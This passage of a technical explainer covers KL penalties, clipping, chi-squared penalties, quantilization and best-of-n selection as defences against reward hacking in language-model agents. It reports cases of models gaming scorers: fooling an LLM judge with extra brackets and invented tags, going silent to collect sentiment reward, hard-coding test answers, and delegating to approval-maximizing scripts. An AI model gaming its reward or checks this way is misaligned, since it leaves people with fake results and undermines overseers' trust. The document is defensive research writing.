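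The natural reference is the policy whose actions the approval model learned from, but some designers update the reference during training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a method for training image generators, replaces it with the current policy whenever the divergence between the two passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of updates. He, Ye and colleagues argue that without these updates, the growing penalty comes to dominate training and progress stalls.

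Refreshing the reference policy weakens the limit, however. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the second round multiplies the first round's probabilities by $e^{A(a)/\beta}$ again. After $i$ rounds, the policy is the same as after a single round with a coefficient of β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) also shows this. In the four-action example, four rounds at a conservative β = 2 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.5, which has a true value of −1.35.

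Real training doesn't follow this equivalence closely. On a summarization task, Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference at regular intervals, and a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against the dataset's summaries rose from 62.2 percent under a fixed reference to 78.1 percent. No fixed β that they tried matched this. They attribute the gain to training long enough between resets for the policy to settle in regions where the reward model is more accurate. A designer who resets the reference should still track divergence from the original policy and run the trusted evaluation before each reset.

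PPO and related algorithms also limit how far a single update can move the policy from its own recent version. This slows the policy's departure from the reference but does not keep it close, since many small updates can add up to a large change.

### Ending the penalty where the step ends

Ordinary reinforcement learning code that treats the token penalties as rewards credits each token with all the rewards that follow it. This is correct within a step, because early tokens affect the penalties on later ones. But if the sum of rewards continues past the end of the step, the agent is no longer myopic, even if the code cuts off approval correctly.

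Suppose β = 1 and the agent has two options at step 3. The first leads to a situation where its trained policy will diverge from the reference by 2 nats, and the second to one where it will diverge by 0.2. The second option avoids 1.8 points of later penalty, so training would favour it even if the overseer's approval of it were a full point lower. Since a KL divergence is never negative, an agent that faces only penalties in the future also has a reason to end the task early.

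In the causal diagrams of Farquhar and colleagues, every later penalty becomes a utility node, and arrows again lead to it from the current action through later states, so their theorem about control incentives no longer applies. To prevent this, the designer sums approval and penalties for each token only to the end of the step that contains it. If the algorithm uses a learned estimate of future reward as a baseline, that estimate must predict the same shortened sum. A penalty that the code differentiates directly, as in GRPO, does not cause this problem, because each token's term changes only that token's probabilities.

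### How a small average leaves room for a common exploit

A KL limit restrains rare actions much less tightly than a probability ratio cap does. A cap of 10 would hold the exploit to a probability of 0.01, while a limit of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, allows it to reach about 0.43:

$$0.43\,\ln\frac{0.43}{0.001}+0.57\,\ln\frac{0.57}{0.999}\approx 2.29$$

The mean true value of that policy is about −4. It is not quite the policy that training would find, because the penalized optimum also spends some of its divergence on good actions. But at 2.30 nats the optimum still takes the exploit 32 percent of the time, for a mean true value of about −2.2. (Quantilization enforces a ratio cap by construction, so it excludes both policies.)

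When scores have no upper limit, how much approval a policy can gain this way depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if approval under the reference policy is heavy-tailed, then for any target mean approval and any positive bound on KL divergence, some policy reaches the target while staying within the bound.

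Their construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of scoring above it to $1/t$. These actions add about one point or more to mean approval, since each scores at least $t$. If the reference policy exceeds the threshold with probability $p_t$, the divergence is roughly

$$\frac1t\,\ln\frac{1/t}{p_t}$$

With a heavy tail such as $p_t=t^{-3}$, a threshold of 100 requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the reference policy, and a threshold of 10,000 requires about 0.002. With an exponential tail, $p_t=e^{-t}$, both require about 1 nat, so raising the threshold doesn't reduce the divergence. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but occasionally takes an action with an extremely high score. If true value is light-tailed, its mean stays near its value under the reference policy, however high approval climbs.

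Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, true value increases without bound as β approaches zero, provided it has no upper limit. They then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and so light-tailed, although the 7-billion-parameter model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could use to raise its mean score much without departing far from the reference policy. Producing the best string 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out more exploitable ones.

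Light tails alone don't make an approval model safe, because the proof also requires the model's error to be independent of true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed with variance 1. Approval equals true value, except that when true value is between −1 and 1, approval also includes normal noise with variance 4. Approval is correct on average at every level of true value. Yet the most extreme approval scores come from the noise, so selecting for higher and higher approval drives mean true value back to zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this general kind explains why true value fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

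### A reference policy that only imitates people

The reference policy for a language model is usually a model trained to imitate human writing, so a penalty measures the agent's divergence from the imitator, not from people. The agent's divergence from people can be large even when both the agent and people diverge little from the imitator. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 percent because its training data don't rule the action out. People's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people.

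Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator would have this problem. Their imitator averages the predictions of all computer programs, giving more weight to programs that are shorter and that predict the data well. For every program that imitates people, there is a slightly longer one that imitates people until some event that has never happened before, and then maximizes reward. No data can separate the two until the event occurs. If the extra code takes 30 bits, the longer program keeps at least $2^{-30}$ of the shorter one's weight. An agent can therefore switch to reward maximization and incur a penalty of at most about 21 nats over its whole lifetime, even if no person would ever behave that way. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

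No real system works like this, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation and earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, which Mixtral wrote. Mixtral was also the reference policy. Allowed 20 nats of divergence over 256 tokens, the agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. This made empty replies from the student likely, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so the agent could continue with almost no further divergence. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's transcripts better in 88.7 percent of comparisons.

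Agents limited to 10 nats changed in the same way, but less completely. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, a reference policy that matched the conversations in Mixtral's training data could have allowed this behaviour only if roughly one conversation in 22,000 looked like it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers who keep responding with silence are even that common. If they are right, the agents moved farther from human behaviour than from Mixtral.

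Myopic optimization with a penalty at each step would weaken this strategy, because the agent accepted the penalty for the first silences in order to collect reward from later ones. The problem would remain, though, because a long step leaves room for the same trade, with the first tokens establishing a simple pattern and the rest continuing it at little penalty. Earlier steps also remain in the context, so once the agent has behaved strangely for a while, a reference model that continues the pattern will assign a higher probability to more strange behaviour, and the penalty for it will shrink.

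Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks a person for help with the leftover probability. If one of those models is accurate, a policy close to this reference is at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with an ensemble, but they hesitate to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

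### Whether the penalty improves on stopping early

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score. This fits the formula, since the penalized optimum has the highest approval that any policy can reach at its divergence, but the formula does not ensure that the extra approval is real. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, which had about the same effect as stopping training early.

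They warned that the result might depend on their training settings. Ackermann and colleagues got a better result when they trained language models of several sizes to follow instructions, stopping each run early based on its training win rate. A tuned penalty raised a 3-billion-parameter model's test win rate from 44.2 to 52.8 percent, so it helped even with early stopping. But GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so this is weaker evidence about true value.

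### Changing the score or the penalty

The simplest repair is to *clip* approval, treating every score above some limit as equal to it. With a limit of 2, the exploit in the four-action example scores no higher than the good action. At β = 0.5, clipping lowers the exploit's probability from 0.252 to 0.006 and raises mean true value from −1.35 to 1.48. Even as β approaches zero, the policy chooses between the good action and the exploit in their original ratio of 99 to 1, which gives a mean true value of 1.88.

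Clipping works because, when scores have a limited range, the penalty caps how much the optimal policy can raise any action's probability relative to the reference policy. For scores between 0 and 2, the cap is a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, or about 55 at β = 0.5. Raising the maximum score to 4 increases the cap at the same β to about 2,981.

The limit should lie near the highest approval that good actions earn, which the designer can find by checking high-scoring actions with the trusted evaluation. At β = 0.5, a limit of 3 lets the exploit score above good actions again and gives a true value of 1.05. A limit of 1 makes good actions score no higher than fair ones and gives 1.04. Clipping doesn't help against an exploit that scores no higher than good actions. Kwa and colleagues add that clipping can do harm when true value itself has extreme outcomes, because a trading agent with clipped rewards,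 for example, has no reason to prefer a large loss to an enormous one.

Another repair replaces the KL divergence with one that charges much more for making a rare action common. The chi-squared divergence averages squared probability ratios:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}-1$$

Raising the exploit to 0.43 costs 2.29 nats of KL divergence, but its chi-squared divergence is about 184. With a penalty of $\lambda\chi^2$, the optimum is

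$$\pi(a)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,\max\Big\{0,\frac{A(a)-\nu}{2\lambda}\Big\}$$

where the constant $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An action's multiplier now grows in proportion to its approval instead of exponentially. In the example, λ = 0.15 gives a mean approval of 1.49 and a mean true value of 1.34. A KL penalty tuned to the same mean approval gives a true value of only 0.52.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that training with a chi-squared penalty can improve true reward when the score correlates with it under the reference policy. The reasoning is short for a single step. Rescale approval and true value so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Approval is then $\rho$ times true value plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an uncorrelated error, also of variance 1. A policy can shift the average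 of that error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

$$\text{gain in true value}\;\ge\;\frac{\text{gain in approval}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.81. At λ = 0.15, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.46 in the original units, and the actual gain is 0.75. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the designer's estimate of $\rho$. In a sample that happens to contain no exploit, approval and true value agree perfectly, so the designer would estimate a correlation of 1.

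In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, chi-squared penalties were also less sensitive than KL penalties to the choice of coefficient, and they often achieved higher true reward. The version they recommend compares how often two policies visit each combination of situation and action over a whole task. This would catch an agent that gradually drifts into unfamiliar situations, but it also makes later situations part of the objective. For a myopic agent, the designer should apply the divergence separately to the action probabilities at each step.

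Ackermann and colleagues replace the penalty on distance from the reference policy with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the action greatly changes the score, and that a score that changes so abruptly is probably wrong. Their method subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective, which steers training toward flatter regions. The code computes this correction by comparing the gradient before and after moving the policy's parameters slightly along it. In the instruction-following experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate was 59.2 percent with this method and 52.8 percent with the KL penalty.

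This method depends on exploits being sharp. If an approval model overrates every long answer by a similar amount, the exploit is a plateau, and Ackermann and colleagues concede that their method could favour it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that the correction comes entirely from the scorer's output and its derivatives, so it adds no independent information about which high-scoring actions are correct.

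The selective penalty in *GARDO* does use outside information, from two additional reward models that score each image. An image counts as uncertain if the main score ranks it much higher within its batch than the other two do, and the KL penalty applies only to the most uncertain images, about 10 percent. The researchers trained an image generator to render legible text. Without a penalty, text accuracy reached 0.93, but a measure of human preference not used in training fell from 9.70 to 8.11. With an ordinary KL penalty, the preference measure was 9.89 and accuracy was 0.86. With the full method, they were 9.75 and 0.92.

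The full method also rewards variety among the images. Without that reward, the preference measure was 9.22, lower than with the ordinary penalty, so selective penalties and reference resets do not account for the whole result. No one has shown that they work for an agent's steps. The idea could carry over if a designer has several approval models with different errors, but if an exploit scored highly on all of them, the method would treat those scores as certain and not penalize the exploit.

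### Why some developers drop the penalty

Several developers of reasoning models now train without a KL term. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, omits it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its initial policy. To avoid reward hacking, DAPO's developers chose a rule-based reward that compares the final answer with the correct one. The *Compass-Thinker-7B Technical Report* (2025) also uses rule-based rewards and reports that removing the KL term did not make training less stable.

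*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the clearest argument. The penalty is critical when the reward comes from a learned model, because that model is reliable only near the policy that produced its training data. A rule that checks an answer works equally well on unfamiliar responses, so the concern disappears. (This is too optimistic for some rules, as hard-coded test answers show.)

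Some training runs have needed the penalty even with rule-based rewards. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without it, and a coefficient of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. But such a small coefficient would do little to keep an agent from an exploit that scores much higher.

The case for dropping the penalty assumes a scorer that stays accurate far from the reference policy, so it does not carry over to a learned approval model. Ackermann and colleagues tested a rule-based checker and a small language model judge on the same school mathematics problems. With the rule-based checker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.9 percent accuracy without regularization and 72.4 percent with a KL penalty. With the language model judge, the penalized model reached 55.5 percent, while the unregularized one fell from 37.5 percent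 before training to 1.9 percent. The judge was given the correct answer each time, yet unregularized models in these experiments learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

The exploits can be even cruder. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check mathematical answers and then trained a policy against it. The policy learned to get its outputs accepted by using a single character, such as an opening brace, or long runs of meaningless text, and training eventually collapsed.

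## Sampling from the best fraction of ordinary actions

A KL penalty limits a policy's average departure from ordinary behaviour, but one rare action can still become common. Quantilization limits how much more likely each action can become. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). Her quantilizer chooses at random among the reference policy's best actions instead of taking the single best one. If the reference policy imitates people, the result is a compromise between a person and a maximizer, as MIRI wrote in its announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015).

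### Which actions belong to the top fraction

The fraction $q$ refers to probability, not the number of different actions. In the four-action example, the good action and the exploit make up half the list, but the reference policy takes one or the other only 10 percent of the time, so together they are exactly its top tenth.

For any $q$ below 1, let $M$ be the lowest score that the reference policy exceeds with probability at most $q$. Let $p_{>}$ be the probability that it scores above $M$, and $p_{=}$ the probability that it scores exactly $M$. The quantilizer's probabilities are then

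$$Q_q(a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{q} & \text{if } A(a)>M\\[2ex] \dfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{q}\cdot\dfrac{q-p_{>}}{p_{=}} & \text{if } A(a)=M\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } A(a)<M\end{cases}$$

The middle line handles ties at the threshold by dividing the remaining probability among the tied actions in proportion to how often the reference policy takes them. This is the rule in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). According to Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Taylor's paper allows any order among tied actions.

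The choice of tie-breaking rule matters when an approval model returns only 0 or 1. Suppose $q$ is 0.1 and the model approves 70 percent of the reference policy's actions, so that all the approved actions tie for the top tenth. Under the proportional rule, the quantilizer samples from all of them, and each becomes about 1.43 times as likely as under the reference policy. If the code instead breaks ties by an arbitrary rule, such as putting the shortest action first, it could make a short exploit ten times as likely. A stricter model that approves only 5 percent of actions causes a different problem, because a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ then takes a disapproved action half the time.

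### A bound on costs that nobody has specified

The fraction $(q-p_{>})/p_{=}$ is never more than 1, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. Multiplying by any non-negative cost $c(a)$ and adding up gives Taylor's guarantee:

$$Q_q(a)\le\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{q}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,c(a)$$

The bound applies to any harm that the approval model overlooks, even if the designer doesn't know what it is. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ causes at most 10 times the reference policy's expected harm, and one with $q=0.01$ at most 100 times. The bound also covers groups of actions. A language model can phrase the same exploit in hundreds of ways, but the combined probability of all the versions is at most $1/q$ times what it is under the reference policy.

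To apply this to true value, let $k$ be the average amount, under the reference policy, by which approval overstates an action's true value. The quantilizer's mean true value is then at least its mean approval minus $k/q$. In the example, approval overstates only the exploit, by 14 points, so $k$ is 0.001 × 14 = 0.014.

| $q$ | Probability of the exploit | Mean approval | $k/q$ | Mean true value |
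|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (reference policy) | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 1.20 | 0.03 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.14 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 4.00 | 14.00 | −10.00 |

Here the actual loss equals the bound in every row, because the only overrated action also has the highest score. If the approval model also overrated some poor actions, the quantilizer would leave many of them out, and its loss would be lower than the bound.

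*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, warns that turning up a quantilizer's risk setting will seem to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, for example, lowering $q$ from $0.1$ to $0.01$ raises approval slightly but cuts true value by more than half, and lowering it to $0.001$ makes the exploit certain.

### Why no other policy does better under the same cap

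Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among policies that satisfy this bound. If a policy makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does, it breaks the bound when all the hidden cost lies on that action. The bound therefore holds for every possible cost only if the policy caps each action's probability at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)/q$. Under that cap, a policy gets the most approval by giving the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

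This argument assumes that the designer knows only the average harm under the reference policy, not which actions cause it. A designer who knows that certain actions are exploits should forbid them.

Every action that the 0.1-quantilizer takes in the example is ten times as likely as it was before quantilizing, so its KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The KL-penalized optimum described earlier has the same divergence but takes the exploit 32 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the quantilizer. A KL penalty with β near 1.4 can also hold the exploit to 1 percent, but it leaves most of the probability on the poor and fair actions and achieves a true value of only 0.84.

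### When approval can also be too low

The simple bound requires costs that are never negative. If the designer measures only the average error of the approval model, underestimates can cancel overestimates, and a small average error may hide large ones in both directions. Carey extends the guarantee to this case. Suppose approval overstates true value by at most $k$ on average, after such cancellation, and never understates any action by more than $c$. Then

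$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\text{true value}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\text{approval}]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

With $q=0.1$ and $c=1$, the last term alone subtracts 9 points. The approval model could overrate the top tenth of actions by 9 points, underrate the rest by 1, and still have an average error of zero.

If underestimates have no limit, a quantilizer with $q<1$ has no guarantee, and only imitating the reference policy has one. Carey proves that if overestimates have a limit and underestimates don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximization, depending on the numbers.

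A designer can avoid this difficulty by recording an error of zero, instead of a negative one, when the trusted evaluation shows that approval was too low for an action. The resulting $k$ is larger, but it includes only overestimates, so the simple bound applies again.

### Running a quantilizer with a language model

A language model has too many possible actions to list, but the code can approximate the top fraction by sampling. At each step, it draws $N$ candidate actions from the reference policy without executing any of them. The approval model scores each candidate as a whole. The code keeps the best $m=qN$ candidates, picks one uniformly at random and executes it. With $q=0.1$ and $N=100$, it chooses among the best ten.

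Finite sampling does not weaken the cap. An action with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$ appears $N\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$ times in an average batch, and each copy has at most a $1/m$ chance of being the one the code picks. The action's overall probability is therefore at most

$$N\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\cdot\frac1m=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{q}$$

This holds for any batch size, including $m=1$, which is best-of-n selection. But it is an average over batches. In the example, about 9.5 percent of batches of 100 contain the exploit, and the chance of picking it from one of those batches is about one in ten.

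A small batch lowers performance somewhat, because if fewer than ten of the 100 candidates are good actions or exploits, the code fills the remaining places with fair actions. The mean true value is 1.76 with 100 candidates and 1.84 with 1,000, compared with 1.88 for the exact quantilizer.

Several shortcuts do break the cap:

- If the code removes duplicates before ranking, a rare exploit counts as much as an action that appeared fifty times.
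- If it samples at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, the candidates come from a different policy, and the bound applies to that policy instead.
- If it reuses a score threshold from earlier situations, perhaps only 2 percent of actions will exceed it in the current one, and each of these becomes 50 times as likely.
- If it runs the whole procedure ten times and keeps the best result, an action can become 100 times as likely at $q=0.1$.

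Drawing 100 candidates at every step takes a lot of compute. The designer can move most of that work into training by running the quantilizer on many recorded situations and training a copy of the reference policy to imitate the selected actions. The trained policy needs only one draw per step, but it imitates the quantilizer imperfectly, so some actions may exceed the cap.

A run-time check can limit the damage. For each sampled action, the code computes the ratio $r$ of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, using the token sums described earlier. If $r$ is greater than $1/q$, the code keeps the action with probability $1/(qr)$ and otherwise draws a new one from the reference policy. No action can then be more than $1/q+1$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, or 11 times at $q=0.1$.

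Using the trained policy as the reference for another round weakens the cap, just as it weakens a KL penalty. In the four-action example, one round at $q=0.1$ raises the exploit's probability to 1 percent, a second raises it to 10 percent, and a third makes it certain.

It is unclear whether anyone has trained a language-model agent explicitly as a quantilizer. An undated comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, says that how to train one is an open problem, and the introductory post *explained simply quantilizers* says the idea is only theoretical so far, but both sources are informal. The experiments described below, by Carey and by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, used much simpler agents.

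### When the reference policy is unsafe

All of these bounds multiply the reference policy's own risk. If that policy deletes a user's files once in 100,000 steps, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ may do so once in 1,000. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error. The imitator described earlier, which gave a 1 percent probability to an action that people never take, would let a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ take that action every time.

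The average cost can be high even when the reference policy is good on the whole. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, a trading agent's ordinary trades might gain or lose 5 points with equal probability, for reasons that the approval model misses entirely. The gains and losses cancel on average, but approval overstates each losing trade by 5 points, and half the trades lose, so $k$ is 2.5. At $q=0.1$, the bound allows an average loss of 25 points, which is useless because no trade can lose more than 5. Selecting by approval may not favour losing trades at all, but the guarantee doesn't rule out that it does.

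A single action can start a process that the cap doesn't limit. An agent might write a script that searches for the output with the highest approval, or hand the task to another agent that maximizes approval. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if the reference policy rarely does so. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilize too. Both points are right, and which one matters more depends on the reference policy. Many software agents routinely run search scripts and launch other agents, so for them the cap offers little protection against delegation.

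### When exploits crowd the top fraction

Suppose the reference policy chooses exploits with total probability $\varepsilon$, and they all score higher than any other action. The quantilizer then chooses an exploit with probability $\varepsilon/q$, capped at 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 percent, it chooses one half the time at $q=0.1$ and always at $q=0.05$. This could easily happen to a coding agent whose reference policy has already learned to hard-code test answers. A designer could use an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to do this, as the reference policy, or block the known exploit before ranking.

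*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analysed how the result of quantilizing depends on the balance of good options and exploits. In its model, the agent observes the correct reward in most states, but a sensor error or a software bug can make the observed reward wrong in a few "corrupt" states. The quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one uniformly at random and stays there. It samples states rather than a reference policy's actions, and its threshold is a reward level rather than a fraction of probability.

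Let $x$ be the largest share of states that may be corrupt, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are plentiful, so that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all states make the list. In the worst case, every corrupt state is on it too and has a true reward of 0. The agent then picks a corrupt state with probability at most $x/(1-\delta)$, and its average true reward is at least

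$$\delta\Big(1-\frac{x}{1-\delta}\Big)$$

The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt{x}$, which guarantees a long-run average true reward of at least $(1-\sqrt{x})^2$. If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt ($x=0.001$), this bound is about 0.94. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can end up with almost no true reward.

They also compared the quantilizing agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, over 100 runs in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four good tiles had a reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. The last column below gives the average true reward from choosing uniformly at random among the good tiles and the corrupt one.

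| Good tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizing, $\delta=0.2$ | Quantilizing, $\delta=0.8$ | Even choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did far better when there were several good tiles, though its results varied widely between runs. With one good tile and $\delta=0.8$, it did barely better than Q-learning. The threshold can't explain this, because both thresholds exclude the empty tiles and leave the same two tiles on the list. The cause is presumably in the implementation. The grid also violates the theorem's assumption, since most of its tiles are nearly worthless.

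Random choice helps only if the options are spread across different outcomes. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt one. An agent that chooses uniformly at random among the actions reaches the corrupt state almost every time, rather than the half of the time it would if it chose between the two states. A language-model quantilizer samples actions, so it has this weakness whenever many actions that are common under the reference policy lead to the same exploit.

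They expect better results in a boat-racing game where a trained agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. Circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning, so a quantilizer could accept a score about a fifth lower and choose among many winning strategies. They did not test this, and the prediction depends on winning strategies outnumbering variations of circling.

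### Better than maximizing, but not always better than imitating

Carey compared quantilizers with both alternatives on three simulated control tasks, each with a flawed score in place of the real objective. In the first, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right. A reinforcement-learning agent trained on that score stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. In the second, a simulated hopping robot had to keep moving forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so the agent leaned over and fell. In the third, a pinball agent earned points by trapping the ball so that it bounced indefinitely between two bumpers, which Carey's real objective penalized.

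Carey ranked recordings of people playing by the flawed score and trained each quantilizer to imitate only the top fraction. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement-learning agent on the real objective in all three tasks, but somewhat worse than a policy that imitated all the recordings on the car and pinball tasks. On the hopping task, the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ did substantially better than imitation, while those with larger $q$ barely improved on it. Carey overstates these results in the abstract by reporting that quantilization outperformed the baselines.

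Oddly, pinball was the only task that satisfied the conditions of the guarantee. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples from the human distribution and imitated the selected ones imperfectly. The pinball data contained 380 recordings, so a small $q$ would have left very few to learn from. The guarantee also compares true value with the flawed score, and does not imply any improvement over imitation.

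These quantilizers selected whole episodes by their total score, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that selects separately at every step.

### How the ratio grows over many steps

A quantilizer that makes a fresh selection at each step can multiply the probability of each action by up to $1/q$. Over a task of $T$ steps, the probability of a whole sequence of actions can therefore grow by a factor of up to

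$$\Big(\frac1q\Big)^{T}$$

With $q=0.1$ and 20 steps, that is $10^{20}$. The same compounding would happen within a single step if the code applied the selection to each token, so the code should rank complete actions.

This enormous factor matters less if each bad action does its harm independently. The total expected harm is then the sum of the expected harm at each step, and it is at most $1/q$ times what the reference policy would have caused in the same situations. If the reference policy takes an exploit at 0.1 percent of steps, quantilizing at $q=0.1$ can raise the chance of at least one exploit in 50 steps from 4.9 to 39 percent.

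Harm that depends on a combination of actions can grow much faster. Suppose an agent does damage only if it disables a safety check at one step and deploys faulty code at the next. If the reference policy does each independently 1 percent of the time, it does both once in 10,000 tasks. If both actions score highly, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ does each 10 percent of the time, so it does both once in 100 tasks, or 100 times as often.

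Quantilizing whole tasks would limit the increase to tenfold. But ranking whole tasks by their total approval favours early actions that set up high approval later, which is the incentive that myopic optimization removes. A designer who keeps the selection myopic could instead use a larger $q$ at every step. Keeping the factor for a 20-step task at 10 would require a $q$ of 0.89, so the agent would avoid only the lowest-rated 11 percent of its ordinary actions. The designer could also quantilize only a few important steps and let the reference policy handle the others. Three steps at $q=0.1$ give a factor of at most 1,000, however long the task is.

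The agent's own choices can also make later steps riskier. Suppose the approval model gives a high score to a quick fix that leaves several tests failing, and the reference policy hard-codes answers 5 percent of the time when tests are failing. After choosing the quick fix, the quantilizer may hard-code answers up to half the time at the next step. The bound for that step still holds, but the reference policy is now much more dangerous than it was on the tasks where the designer measured $k$.

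## Capping the number of candidates in best-of-n selection

A sampled quantilizer that keeps only its top candidate performs best-of-n selection. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the most widely used ways to improve a language model's responses without further training. The only setting in best-of-n selection is $n$, the number of candidates, so capping $n$ limits the optimization pressure.

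### Selecting during a task, or training on the winners

A designer can apply the rule while the agent works. At each step the agent writes $n$ candidate actions, and the code executes only the one the approval model scores highest. This requires no training, so the designer can change $n$ at any time, or set it to 1 to get the reference policy back. The agent has to generate $n$ times as many actions, though.

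As with a quantilizer, the designer can instead fine-tune a copy of the reference policy to imitate the winning candidates from recorded situations. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's developers fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs this way. The run-time ratio check described for quantilizers is useful here too.

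Both uses are myopic if the approval model scores only the current step, because no later reward affects which candidate wins.

### Why no action becomes more than n times as likely

An action can win only if it is among the candidates. Each draw produces action $a$ with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$, so

$$\pi_n(a)\;\le\;1-\big(1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\big)^n\;\le\;n\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$$

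The middle expression is the chance of drawing $a$ at least once, and it can't exceed the sum of the chances for the $n$ separate draws. This is the same ratio cap as for a quantilizer with $q=1/n$, so the same guarantees follow.

The proof doesn't depend on the scores. The exploit would be selected equally often whether the approval model gave it 4 points or 4 million, so the heavy-tailed errors that can make a KL penalty fail can't make this cap fail.

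Beirami and colleagues also give the exact probabilities when no two actions tie. Let $F(a)$ be the chance that a random action from the reference policy scores no higher than $a$, and $F_-(a)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $a$ only if all $n$ candidates do, so

$$\pi_n(a)=F(a)^n-F_-(a)^n$$

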